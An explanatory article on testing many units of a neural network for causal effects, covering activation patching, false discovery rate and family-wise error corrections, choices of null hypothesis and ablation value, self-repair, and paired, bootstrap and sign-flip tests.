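# Testing many parts of a neural network for causal effects: false discoveries, corrections and dependent tests

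## Why testing many units produces false findings

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. The usual experiment changes one part while the network runs and measures how much the output changes. Researchers repeat this on hundreds or even millions of parts and keep the ones with the largest effects. Some of the parts they keep will have large measured effects only by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem, and it arises whenever people run many tests and report the ones that came out well. Researchers in genomics and brain imaging faced this problem well before interpretability researchers did, and the methods they developed can be applied, with some care, to neural networks.

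A *unit* is any part of a network that a researcher tests separately. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual choices: a single neuron (one number among a layer's activations), an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text), a whole layer, or a direction (a weighted mix of neurons). Directions often come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a layer's activations into many variables, called *latents*, only a few of which are active at once. An *intervention* replaces a unit's activation during a run with zero, an average, or the value the unit took on another input. The *effect* is the resulting change in a chosen measure of the output, averaged over prompts.

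### Patching one attention head

GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model assigns each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and they subtracted the logit of the wrong name, here "John", from that of the right one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

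To find which of the 144 heads produce that preference, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested them one at a time with activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. They first ran the model on the ordinary sentence and saved each head's output. Then they ran it on a corrupted sentence in which "Mary" replaces the second "John", so that "John" becomes the right answer. Finally, they ran the corrupted sentence again but overwrote one head's output with the saved version. If the model's preference shifts back towards "Mary", that head carries some of the information that distinguishes the two sentences.

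The effect is the share of the lost logit difference (LD) that the patch brings back:

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean sentence and −3.5 on the corrupted one, a gap of 7. Patching a head raises the corrupted sentence's logit difference to −2.8. This is an increase of 0.7, so the head's effect is 0.7/7, or 0.1.

Mueller and colleagues give a more general form that covers other interventions as well:

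IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

IE is the indirect effect, m is the output measure, x is the input, and z₁ is the unit's value without intervention. The "do" means that the researcher sets the unit to z₂. The order of subtraction affects only the sign of the effect. The choice of z₂ matters because some values can distort the results. Wang and colleagues found that setting heads to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a head's average activation, so they used averages instead.

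Zhang and Nanda patched all 144 heads in this way and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. To avoid judging by eye, they counted a head as detected when its effect was two standard deviations from the mean effect. This rule has no associated error rate. If the 144 effects were pure noise following a bell curve, about six or seven would still be more than two standard deviations from the mean, because the rule compares each effect with the spread of all the effects, and some will fall at the edges of that spread.

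In this case the detections hold up, since all of them are among the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified through extensive manual inspection. But the sweep missed much of that set. With the logit difference as its measure, it found only one of the three main heads that copy the name to the output. Zhang and Nanda could check their detections only because Wang and colleagues had already studied this behaviour, and a new behaviour has no list of known heads to check against. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) accordingly describes a sweep over components as exploratory work, useful for generating hypotheses that a confirmatory experiment then has to check.

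Researchers still patch units and then select among them. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) calls patching one of the field's foundational techniques. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies how a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, can flip a model's choice. In most models, the researchers patch the top 8 or 16 heads together, and they report the result on examples they did not use for discovery.

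### How chance gets in

Repeating a patch on the same prompt and model gives the same result, apart from rounding, so the random error comes from the sample of prompts rather than from measurement. A head's effect varies from prompt to prompt, and the researcher wants the average over all prompts of a given kind but has only a few hundred.

Suppose a head's effect averages zero over all possible prompts but varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Over 100 prompts, the measured average has a standard error of 0.5/√100 = 0.05. One such head has about a 1 in 200 chance of a measured average beyond 0.14 in either direction. With 144 independent heads like it, the largest average in either direction exceeds 0.14 about half the time. With 32,768 independent units like it, a plausible number of latents for one sparse autoencoder, the largest exceeds 0.21 more often than not.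 Ranking the units by measured effect would therefore put some at the top even though the true average effect of every unit is zero.

A *null hypothesis* is the statement that a test may reject, usually that the unit has no effect or none beyond some stated amount. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. When the null hypothesis is true, a correct p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as the textbook chapter *False Discovery Rate Control* explains, so it falls below 0.05 one time in twenty. Rejecting a null hypothesis counts as a *discovery*, even if that hypothesis is true.

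A one-in-twenty chance of a false positive may be tolerable for a single test, but false positives add up across a *family*, the set of tests over which a researcher wants to limit errors jointly. If the null hypothesis is true for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, testing each at p < 0.05 gives 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 false positives on average. For 32,768 latents, the average is about 1,638, and tightening the threshold to 0.001 still leaves about 33. Families also grow quickly when researchers divide the network more finely. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified make up 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position in their sentences, so testing each head at each position takes more than two thousand tests instead of 144.

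If the 144 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 99.9%, because the chance that every p-value stays above 0.05 is 0.95¹⁴⁴, or about 0.0006.

That last figure assumes the tests are independent, but the average of 7.2 holds even if they aren't. If all 144 tests always gave the same result, 95 studies in 100 would have no false positives and the other five would have 144 each, which still averages 7.2. Tests on the units of a real network fall somewhere between these two extremes.

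### Two ways to count the errors

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) sorts the outcomes of m tests into a table. Of the m null hypotheses, m₀ are true, and the researcher rejects R.

| | Not rejected | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis true | U | V | m₀ |
| Null hypothesis false | T | S | m − m₀ |
| Total | m − R | R | m |

The researcher knows m and can count R, but cannot observe the other quantities. These include V, the number of false discoveries, which matters most here.

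The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability that V is at least 1, so a study with one false discovery counts the same as a study with fifty. The *false discovery proportion* is V/R, the share of a study's discoveries that are false, and is defined as zero when there are no discoveries. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected value of that proportion, or its average over many hypothetical repetitions of the study.

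If 20 of the 144 heads affect the output and a test at p < 0.05 catches all 20, the other 124 yield 6.2 false discoveries on average, so roughly 24% of the reported heads are false. The FWER is 99.8% if the tests are independent. Whether this is a bad result depends on what the list is for. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), a page of statistics notes, describes one or two extra spots on a brain map from about sixteen thousand tests as probably fine. If 100 of the autoencoder's 32,768 latents matter and the test catches every one, it also produces about 1,633 false discoveries on average, and some 94% of the list is wrong. This share is higher than for the heads, at the same threshold, because real effects are much rarer among the latents.

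When every null hypothesis is true, the FDR equals the FWER, because every discovery is false and the proportion of false discoveries is 1 whenever there is at least one. Otherwise the FDR is never larger than the FWER and can be much smaller. Benjamini and Hochberg control the average proportion because nobody can guarantee that the proportion will stay under 10% in every study. If there are no real effects, a single rejection makes it 100%. A researcher who controls the FDR at 10% may therefore still get a list of discoveries in which 30% are false.

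### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In the best-known demonstration of this problem, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*) put a dead salmon in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen across small blocks of tissue (voxels). They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations, then ran an ordinary analysis, testing in each of 8,064 voxels whether the signal was higher during the photographs than at rest. With a threshold of p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster size of three voxels, sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. When they controlled the FWER or the FDR instead, no voxels passed, even at a lenient level of 0.25.

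Even at a threshold of 0.001, testing 8,064 true null hypotheses produces about eight false positives on average. The analysis found sixteen. One likely reason for the excess is that neighbouring voxels share noise, partly because the analysis smooths the image, so false positives occur in clumps. A clump in the brain cavity looks much more like a real finding than scattered voxels would. The analysis also did not account for noise that carries over from one scan to the next.

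Bennett and colleagues later wrote the poster up as a journal article, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2010), and counted how often other researchers corrected for the number of tests. They found corrections in 193 of 260 studies (74%) in *NeuroImage* in 2008, and in 9 of 42 at one conference poster session. Every major software package already offered the corrections, and Bennett and colleagues suspected that people did not want to put their results at risk. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and a Scientific American blog post, *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, credits it with changing how people think about correction in brain imaging.

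*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a counterpart to the salmon study using BERT, a language model, with random weights, so that it had learned nothing. The study fed the model 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged each layer's activations over each sentence, and broke the averages down into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. It then correlated every component in every layer with whether the text was positive or negative, and coloured in each combination with p < 0.05. Without correction, some combinations were "significant". The paper left out any correction on purpose, to copy the original study, and predicts that these weak correlations would disappear under Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg, the standard corrections for the FWER and the FDR.

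The figure shows only that, without a correction, a normal-looking analysis will find sentiment units in a network that never learned about sentiment. It is not evidence that published circuits are false, and it bears on patching only by analogy, because the analysis measures correlations and does not intervene on the network. The paper describes this as the easy case and is more concerned with effects that are well above chance but also appear in a randomised network. No correction for the number of tests will remove those effects, so results also need to be tested against randomised networks.

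### Why genomics and neuroimaging got there first

Researchers in genomics and neuroimaging faced the problem first because their instruments began to produce thousands of measurements at once. *False Discovery Rate Control* uses a prostate data set of 6,033 genes in 102 subjects, where a threshold of 0.05 would flag about 300 genes even if none mattered. A typical volume from a human brain scan has 130,000 voxels. Fifty years earlier, Bennett and colleagues remark, few researchers considered running thousands of tests on a single question, because they would have had to do the calculations by hand. Interpretability researchers faced the problem later. According to Mueller and colleagues, they could read the small networks of the 1980s and 1990s more or less directly, they relied on visualisation and other correlational methods as networks grew in the 2010s, and scoring individual neurons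 and heads by intervention became popular only around 2020.

The evidence also differs in kind. A geneticist who finds a gene more active in people with a disease cannot tell from that alone whether the gene drives the disease, the disease changes the gene's activity, or something else drives both. An interpretability researcher who overwrites one head's output and leaves the rest alone knows that the overwrite caused any change in the model's output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces how researchers first read attention weights as explanations and turned to interventions after critics showed that the weights do not reliably reveal what matters. Prompts are also easier to obtain than patients or scanner time, so a researcher can often reduce sampling error by running more of them. False positives remain, though, because the average effect still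 comes from a sample of prompts and the researcher still selects the units that stand out from a long list. Running more prompts also aggravates an old problem in significance testing, which is that even a trivial effect will produce a tiny p-value if the sample is large enough. Hardly any unit has an effect of exactly zero, because most units feed into much of the computation that follows.

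## Stating what counts as no effect

A p-value is a probability, so a researcher computing one has to specify what could have varied by chance. Repeating the same patch on the same prompt gives the same result, so the source of chance is usually the sampling of prompts. A researcher interested only in the prompts in the sample would have nothing to test.

What counts as no effect depends on what the researcher treats as random, which can be something other than the prompts. To test whether an attention head does more than an ordinary head, a researcher treats the choice of comparison head as random. To test whether training produced a result, a researcher treats the weights as random and compares the trained network with copies that have fresh random weights.

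In patching, the choice of prompt that supplies the replacement value is another source of chance. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, studied how Qwen3.6-27B, a language model with 64 layers, moves something it has inferred from a text to the position where it answers. For each prompt, a randomly chosen "donor" prompt supplied the replacement activations. The effect was how far the patch moved the donor's concept up a ranking of the whole vocabulary, read from a later layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a task about objects that swap places, Mazaheri patched 42 components and controlled the FDR at 5%. Four random pairings of prompts with donors gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components, and only 14 were significant in all four. Of the twelve that were significant in some pairings but not all, ten were single attention heads with effects of 0.001 to 0.005 in either direction.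 A test that treats only the prompts as random does not account for this variation between donor pairings.

### Four null hypotheses

Let dᵤ(x) be the effect of intervening on unit u when the prompt is x, and let θᵤ = E[dᵤ(X)] be its average over all prompts of the kind under study. "No effect" can mean at least four things.

| Null hypothesis | Formula | What is random | What a rejection supports |
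|---|---|---|---|
| Point | θᵤ = 0 | Prompts | The average effect is not exactly zero |
| Margin | −δ ≤ θᵤ ≤ δ | Prompts | The average effect is larger than δ |
| Random-unit | θᵤ is a draw from F | Comparison units | The unit does more than ordinary units |
| Randomised-network | T is a draw from G | Weights | The result is stronger than an untrained network would give |

Here δ is a margin the researcher chooses, F is the distribution of effects among a set of reference units, T is any score for the strength of a result, and G is the distribution of T among networks with random weights. For the random-unit and randomised-network nulls, only an unusually large value counts against the null.

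### Why exactly zero is a poor benchmark

By default, most statistical software tests the point null, which is the hypothesis that an effect is exactly zero. This hypothesis is false for nearly every unit in a network, so whether a test rejects it depends mostly on how many prompts the researcher runs.

Suppose a head adds 0.01 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between prompts. This effect is about 0.3% of the 3.56-logit preference for the right name that Wang and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.05 and the head reaches p < 0.05 about 5.5% of the time, compared with 5% for a head with no effect. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.005 and the head reaches p < 0.05 about half the time. With 100,000 prompts, it does so almost always, although its effect is still just as small.

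Mazaheri ran into this problem with 96 heads and 200 prompts, measuring how much each head's attention shifted towards a passage when the question depended on the passage's language. After Benjamini-Hochberg correction at q = 0.05, 94 of the 96 heads were still significant, and Mazaheri called the correction uninformative. These runs involved no patching, so they show what the heads attend to but aren't direct evidence of what the heads cause. The statistical problem is the same for patching, though. A correction for multiple tests protects against rejecting true null hypotheses, so it can't help much if almost all the null hypotheses are false.

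### Testing against a margin

The obvious repair is to ask for an effect of some minimum size. In its simplest form, with n prompts and a standard deviation of s between them, a test at the 5% level rejects the margin null when

size of the average effect > δ + 1.645 × s/√n

Suppose the researcher decides that a head matters if it accounts for more than 5% of the 3.56 logits, so that δ = 0.178. With s = 0.5, the measured average has to exceed 0.26 for 100 prompts and 0.186 for 10,000 prompts. As the number of prompts grows, this threshold falls towards 0.178, whereas the threshold for the point null falls towards zero.

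In Mazaheri's results, patching head 15 in layer 39 moved the donor's language up the ranking by 0.0194 on average over 60 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0098 to 0.0323. The interval excludes zero, so the test rejects the point null. A reasonable margin is 0.005, because head effects up to that size appeared with some donor pairings but not others in the object-swapping task. The whole interval is above 0.005, so the test rejects the margin null too.

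The width of the interval gives a rough p-value. The standard error is about (0.0323 − 0.0098)/3.92 = 0.0057, so the estimate is about (0.0194 − 0.005)/0.0057 = 2.5 standard errors above the margin of 0.005, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.006. With a margin of 0.01, the same head's estimate is only 1.6 standard errors above the margin, the p-value is about 0.05, and the lower end of the interval is just below the margin. These p-values are approximate because the interval is lopsided. The interval also comes from a single donor pairing, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

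The conclusion changes between a margin of 0.005 and one of 0.01. This is the main objection to margin tests, because a researcher who picks the margin after seeing the results can get whichever answer they like. The researcher therefore has to set the margin before seeing the results, based on the size of the behaviour or on what they intend to do with the list. I don't think researchers can avoid choosing a margin, since using a point null amounts to choosing a margin of zero.

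A margin also lets a researcher show that a unit does *not* matter. If the whole confidence interval lies between −δ and δ, the data rule out any effect large enough to care about. Failing to reject the point null doesn't show this, because a test on a small or noisy sample can miss even large effects. In one of Mazaheri's sweeps, the intervals for twelve components in layers 24 to 33 excluded positive effects above 0.0044. With a margin of 0.005, that is evidence that none of the components moves the donor's concept up by a meaningful amount.

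### Comparing a unit with other units

Head 15 also shows how far the point null and the random-unit null can diverge. Its attention shifted towards the passage by 0.1546, with an interval from 0.1486 to 0.1603. The shift is about 50 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence against the point null. Mazaheri compared it with the shifts of the 72 heads in three other layers. It was at the 91.7th percentile, so about six of those heads shifted more. If head 15 came from the same group as the others, each of the 73 possible ranks would be equally likely, and the chance of ranking seventh or higher would be 7/73, or about 0.1. The comparison therefore gives little evidence against the random-unit null.

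A random-unit test depends heavily on the reference units. If many of them take part in the behaviour, an important unit will look ordinary. The two-standard-deviation rule that Zhang and Nanda used has a similar weakness, because a few very large effects increase the standard deviation and moderate effects then fall short of the threshold.

The reference units should also resemble the tested unit in everything except the property of interest. Mazaheri did this for a direction in layer 39 that represents the donor's language. Removing it lowered the rate at which the patched model gave the donor's answer by 11 to 19 percentage points, depending on the donor pairing. Removing any direction might lower the rate simply because it takes away part of the activation, so Mazaheri also removed random directions, scaled to take away exactly as much. This changed the rate by about one point at most.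 Directions for other languages were a stricter comparison, and removing even the most damaging of the twenty lowered the rate by only 1.4 to 4.2 points.

### Comparing a network with random versions of itself

A unit's effect can exceed both a margin and the effects of its neighbours even without training, because a network with random weights still reflects some of the structure in its architecture and input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test for such effects.

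The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and records a score T. Then they repeat the analysis B times, giving the network new random weights each time. The p-value is roughly the share of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

The paper applies this to *probes*, simple classifiers that learn to predict a label from a layer's activations, by comparing a trained BERT with 100 random reinitialisations of it. The first probes predicted whether a film review was positive or negative, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. The later layers did show a rising trend relative to the random networks, so the result doesn't prove that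 BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

The next probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, on 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and only those layers were more accurate than the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already present in the word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words before the first layer, and remains after passing through random layers. The comparison with random networks measures how much the trained layers add to that information.

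A third experiment used Pythia-160M, another small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them were randomised. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and this fell to about 38% by the last random layer. The trained model's final layers did better by about 25 standard deviations.

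All three experiments concern what a classifier can read from a layer. None of them intervenes on the network, so they don't show which units cause a behaviour. The same test would work for patching in principle, with the score T being, say, a head's patching effect. But a random network can't complete the sentence about Mary and John, so its logit difference will be close to zero on both the clean and the corrupted prompt. The normalised effect divides by the gap between these two logit differences, so it becomes unstable when the gap is tiny. With raw logits, the trained network may score higher only because it can do the task.

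A milder form of randomisation may give a more useful comparison. The paper suggests reinitialising a single block of the network, randomly rotating the activations, shuffling the labels, or using a partly trained checkpoint. Each addresses a different question, so a researcher has to report which one they used.

### When the null hypothesis says that the edge matters

In all the tests so far, the null hypothesis is that the unit does nothing special. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) reversed this for one of the tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They studied *circuits*, the small subnetworks that researchers propose as the explanation of a behaviour. A circuit consists of components and the *edges* between them, each of which carries one component's output to another's input. Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether published circuits contain unnecessary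 edges.

They first measured how much the circuit's score changes when they remove an edge e from a circuit C:

c(e, C) = E|s(C(x), y) − s(C₋ₑ(x), y)|

Here s is the score on the task, y is the right answer, and C₋ₑ is the circuit without the edge. Because of the absolute value, c is above zero for any edge that changes the score on even one prompt, so comparing c with zero would be pointless. The test instead had to compare it with the value of c for edges that don't matter. Those edges couldn't come from the circuit, because the purpose of the test was to find them.

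Their solution was to add edges that are probably irrelevant. They took the circuit, added a random path running from the input to the output, and called the result an *inflated circuit*. Then they removed one of the newly added edges and recorded the change in score. They repeated this 10,000 times for the two circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 times for the others. The null hypothesis for an edge e* in the original circuit C* is

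P(c(e*, C*) > c(eᴵ, Cᴵ)) > 0.9

where Cᴵ is a random inflated circuit and eᴵ is one of its added edges. In words, removing the edge does more than removing an irrelevant edge would at least nine times in ten. Rejecting this hypothesis means that the edge is unnecessary. Shi and colleagues used a significance level of 0.05, divided by the number of edges tested, and counted a circuit as non-minimal if they rejected the hypothesis for at least one edge.

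For a circuit with 50 edges, the significance level for each edge would be 0.001. An edge exactly at the 90% boundary beats 900 of 1,000 reference edges on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The test would therefore classify an edge as unnecessary if it beat fewer than about 870. This is a demanding standard, since an edge that beats 85% of the reference edges still fails. The test also assumes that the added paths are irrelevant. If some of them matter, the benchmark is too high and the test will classify useful edges as unnecessary.

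Shi and colleagues ran two further strict tests. The *equivalence* test checks whether the probability that the circuit outperforms the full model on a given input is within 0.1 of one half, so it is a kind of margin test. For the *independence* test, they removed the circuit and checked whether the remaining model's performance was statistically independent of the full model's. They applied all three tests to six circuits. Two were synthetic, made with Tracr, which compiles a program into a transformer, so the correct circuit is known.

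| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr-P | Compute the proportion of a given token | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr-R | Reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Continue a sequence that appeared earlier | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Indirect object | Complete the sentence about Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Complete a date range with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
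| Docstring | Name the next argument of a Python function | Fail | Fail | Conflicting reports |

Shi and colleagues report in their main results that the docstring circuit passes the minimality test, but in an appendix they write that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges differ significantly from the reference edges. The appendix gives more detail, so the pass is doubtful.

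They then removed edges from the circuits one after another, starting with the least important. The greater-than circuit could lose around half its edges and still match the full model as well as before, and the indirect-object circuit could lose about 20%. This is good evidence for the test, because it shows that the edges it flagged were dispensable together as well as individually.

Passing is harder to interpret than failing. In all three tests, a circuit passes when the test does not reject the null hypothesis, so a test with little power will pass a bad circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often this happens for the equivalence and independence tests. The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.669, on a data set of 40 sequences. The failures on equivalence are much clearer, because the share of inputs on which each circuit outperformed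 the full model was far from one half: 3% for the induction circuit, 7% for the greater-than circuit, 10% for the docstring circuit and 24% for the indirect-object circuit.

Shi and colleagues also found evidence that the circuits are not arbitrary. They compared each one with 100 random circuits, which extends the random-unit null from single units to whole subnetworks. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from the rest of the model.

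Oddly, for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened when Shi and colleagues took the replacement activations from a prompt with different names or dates, but not when they replaced activations with zero. A likely reason is that replacing everything reproduces the model's normal run on the other prompt, while replacing only the circuit leaves the model with a mixture of activations from both prompts.

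### The replacement value is part of the hypothesis

As that result suggests, the measured effect of a head depends on what the intervention puts in place of its activation. A head can have no effect under one kind of replacement and a large effect under another, so the null hypothesis has to specify the replacement.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the output. It can *delete* information about the prompt that later parts of the network need, or it can *spoof* those parts by inserting information that is false or conflicts with everything else the network has computed. They argue that only the harm from deletion measures how much the model depends on the unit.

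To isolate it, they replace the activation with whichever constant does the least damage, and call this *optimal ablation*. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better on average, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average over the losses of the possible constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Any extra damage from zeros, means or random values must therefore come from spoofing.

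They compared the methods on the heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. For the median component, the table gives the effect under optimal ablation as a percentage of the effect under each other method. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the one from counterfactual patching, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Replacement | Value put in place of the activation | Optimal effect as a share of this effect | Rank correlation with counterfactual patching |
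|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | The average over prompts for the task | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | The value from a random prompt for the task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | The value from the same sentence with other names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation gives an effect about nine times as large as optimal ablation does, so a margin of 0.1 would mean something different under the two methods. The rank correlation of 0.59 is more worrying for a search, because it means that the two methods also put the units in noticeably different orders. The drawback of optimal ablation is that the researcher has to fit the constant to data, using separate prompts from those in the test. Fitting it on the test prompts would make the effect look too small.

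Other researchers have similar reservations about zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary, because nothing makes it a neutral state for a component, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation as a check. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation so aggressive that the researchers had to keep more components to preserve performance. They explain that all the components read from and write to a shared running total, the *residual stream*, so setting even an irrelevant component to zero can give later components an input unlike any in training.

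The results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a name with adding random noise to its embedding. When they measured the probability of the right answer, swapping names revealed one of the three heads that copy the name to the output, but neither of the two heads that detect a repeated name. Adding noise revealed none of the copying heads and one of the repeated-name heads. In an experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping.

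The choice of replacement doesn't always change the conclusion. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads that map an item in an ordered series to the next, such as Monday to Tuesday, found that mean and resample ablation gave similar results. A researcher can easily check this by running the search with two kinds of replacement, and should decide beforehand which one the main test will use.

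### When another unit takes over

An intervention on one unit can also miss that unit's role completely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is

Y = A or B

so that Y is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting A to 0 changes nothing, because B still carries the input to the output. Setting B to 0 changes nothing either, because of A. Setting both to 0 makes the output wrong whenever X is 1. The effect of ablating either unit alone is exactly zero on every input, so the point null is true for both of them, and no number of prompts will lead a test to reject it. Yet the output depends entirely on these two units.

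A different intervention does reveal them. If the researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the output changes from 0 to 1. Resample ablation would sometimes do this by chance. If X is 1 half the time, then on a quarter of the trials the true input is 0 but A takes the value 1 from another prompt, so the output flips.

The flip is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as evidence that A belongs in the explanation. By Li and Janson's definition, the flip is a case of spoofing and A has no importance, because replacing A with the best constant, 0, doesn't increase the loss. Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. The model doesn't need A, even though A can control the output. The first fact matters more to a researcher who wants to delete a behaviour, and the second to one who wants to know how the network computes its answer.

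This problem is less tidy in real networks, where later components can change what they do after an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might be expected to teach a network to cope with missing parts.

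Researchers call this *self-repair*. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measures it in GPT-2 small after ablating the three heads that copy the name to the output. If a later component c contributes x꜀ to the logit difference before the ablation and y꜀ after it, its share of the repair is

(y꜀ − x꜀) / Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the later components. Suppose one head goes from −1.0 to −0.2 logits and all the others together gain 0.2. The total repair is 1.0 logit, and that head accounts for 80% of it.

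Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablating single heads in several families of models, on ordinary training text as well as on special tasks. The repair is usually incomplete and varies greatly between prompts. On some prompts, later components overcorrect and push the output further in the original direction than it was before the ablation.

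This makes real effects harder to detect. If a head contributes 0.5 logits directly and later components restore 70% of that, the measured effect is only 0.15. With the same spread between prompts, the researcher needs about eleven times as many prompts to detect it, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. The uneven repair also adds to the spread. And if later components overcorrect on some prompts and undercorrect on others, the positive and negative effects can partly cancel in the average.

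One way around this is to measure the *direct effect*, as *Successor Heads* does. The researcher leaves the run unchanged until the end, then subtracts the head's output from the residual stream and adds the replacement. Later components can't compensate for the change because it never reaches them. But this also misses everything the head does through later components, so a head that only passes information to another head could show no direct effect. The alternative is to ablate several units together, which would reveal the effect of A and B in the two-unit network, but the number of possible combinations grows very quickly.

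## Computing a trustworthy p-value for each unit

A round of interventions produces a table with one row for each prompt and one column for each unit. Each entry is the effect of intervening on that unit with that prompt. To test a null hypothesis about a unit's average effect, a researcher computes a single p-value from its column. The three standard ways to do this are a paired t-test, the bootstrap and a sign-flip test. A comparison with random units is different because it also uses other units' columns.

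### From a column of effects to a p-value

The *paired t-test* is the simplest. It is "paired" because each effect is already a difference between two runs on the same prompt. With n prompts, an average effect d̄ and a standard deviation s,

t = d̄ / (s/√n)

An average effect of 0.15 logits with a standard deviation of 0.5 over 100 prompts gives t = 3, for a two-sided p-value of about 0.003. This calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and that the average effect roughly follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies the second assumption for large samples, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on it for confidence intervals on benchmark scores with fewer than a few hundred data points. The approximation is usually worst in the far tails of the curve, which determine the very small p-values needed in a search over many units.

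The *bootstrap* uses the sample to estimate how the mean effect would vary by chance, instead of assuming a bell curve. The researcher subtracts d̄ from every effect so that the null hypothesis holds in the adjusted data. They then draw n adjusted effects with replacement and average them. After many repetitions, the p-value is roughly the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as d̄. The method also works for medians and other statistics without a convenient formula. It assumes independent prompts and needs a sample that resembles the population.

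The *sign-flip test* goes back to Ronald Fisher in 1935. Suppose five prompts give effects of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.2, for a total of 0.9. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to put plus and minus signs on these five numbers. Three of them give a total of 0.9 or more and three give −0.9 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 6/32, or about 0.19. With hundreds of prompts, the researcher flips signs at random instead of listing every pattern.

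The sign-flipping test is justified because, if effects are symmetric about zero under the null hypothesis, an effect of 0.3 was as likely to have been −0.3. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (Hemerik, Goeman and Finos, 2019) proves that, with this symmetry, the false positive rate stays at or below the chosen level for any number of independent observations, even if the spread differs from prompt to prompt. If the effects are skewed, the test is correct only in the limit of large samples.

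To test against a margin δ, the researcher subtracts δ from every effect before flipping the signs and looks only for large positive totals. This test requires the effects to be symmetric about their mean, as *Nonparametric methods controlling the median of the false discovery proportion* (2025) explains. The sign-flip test is useless for a measure that can't be negative, such as the absolute change in a logit, because the unflipped data always has the largest possible total.

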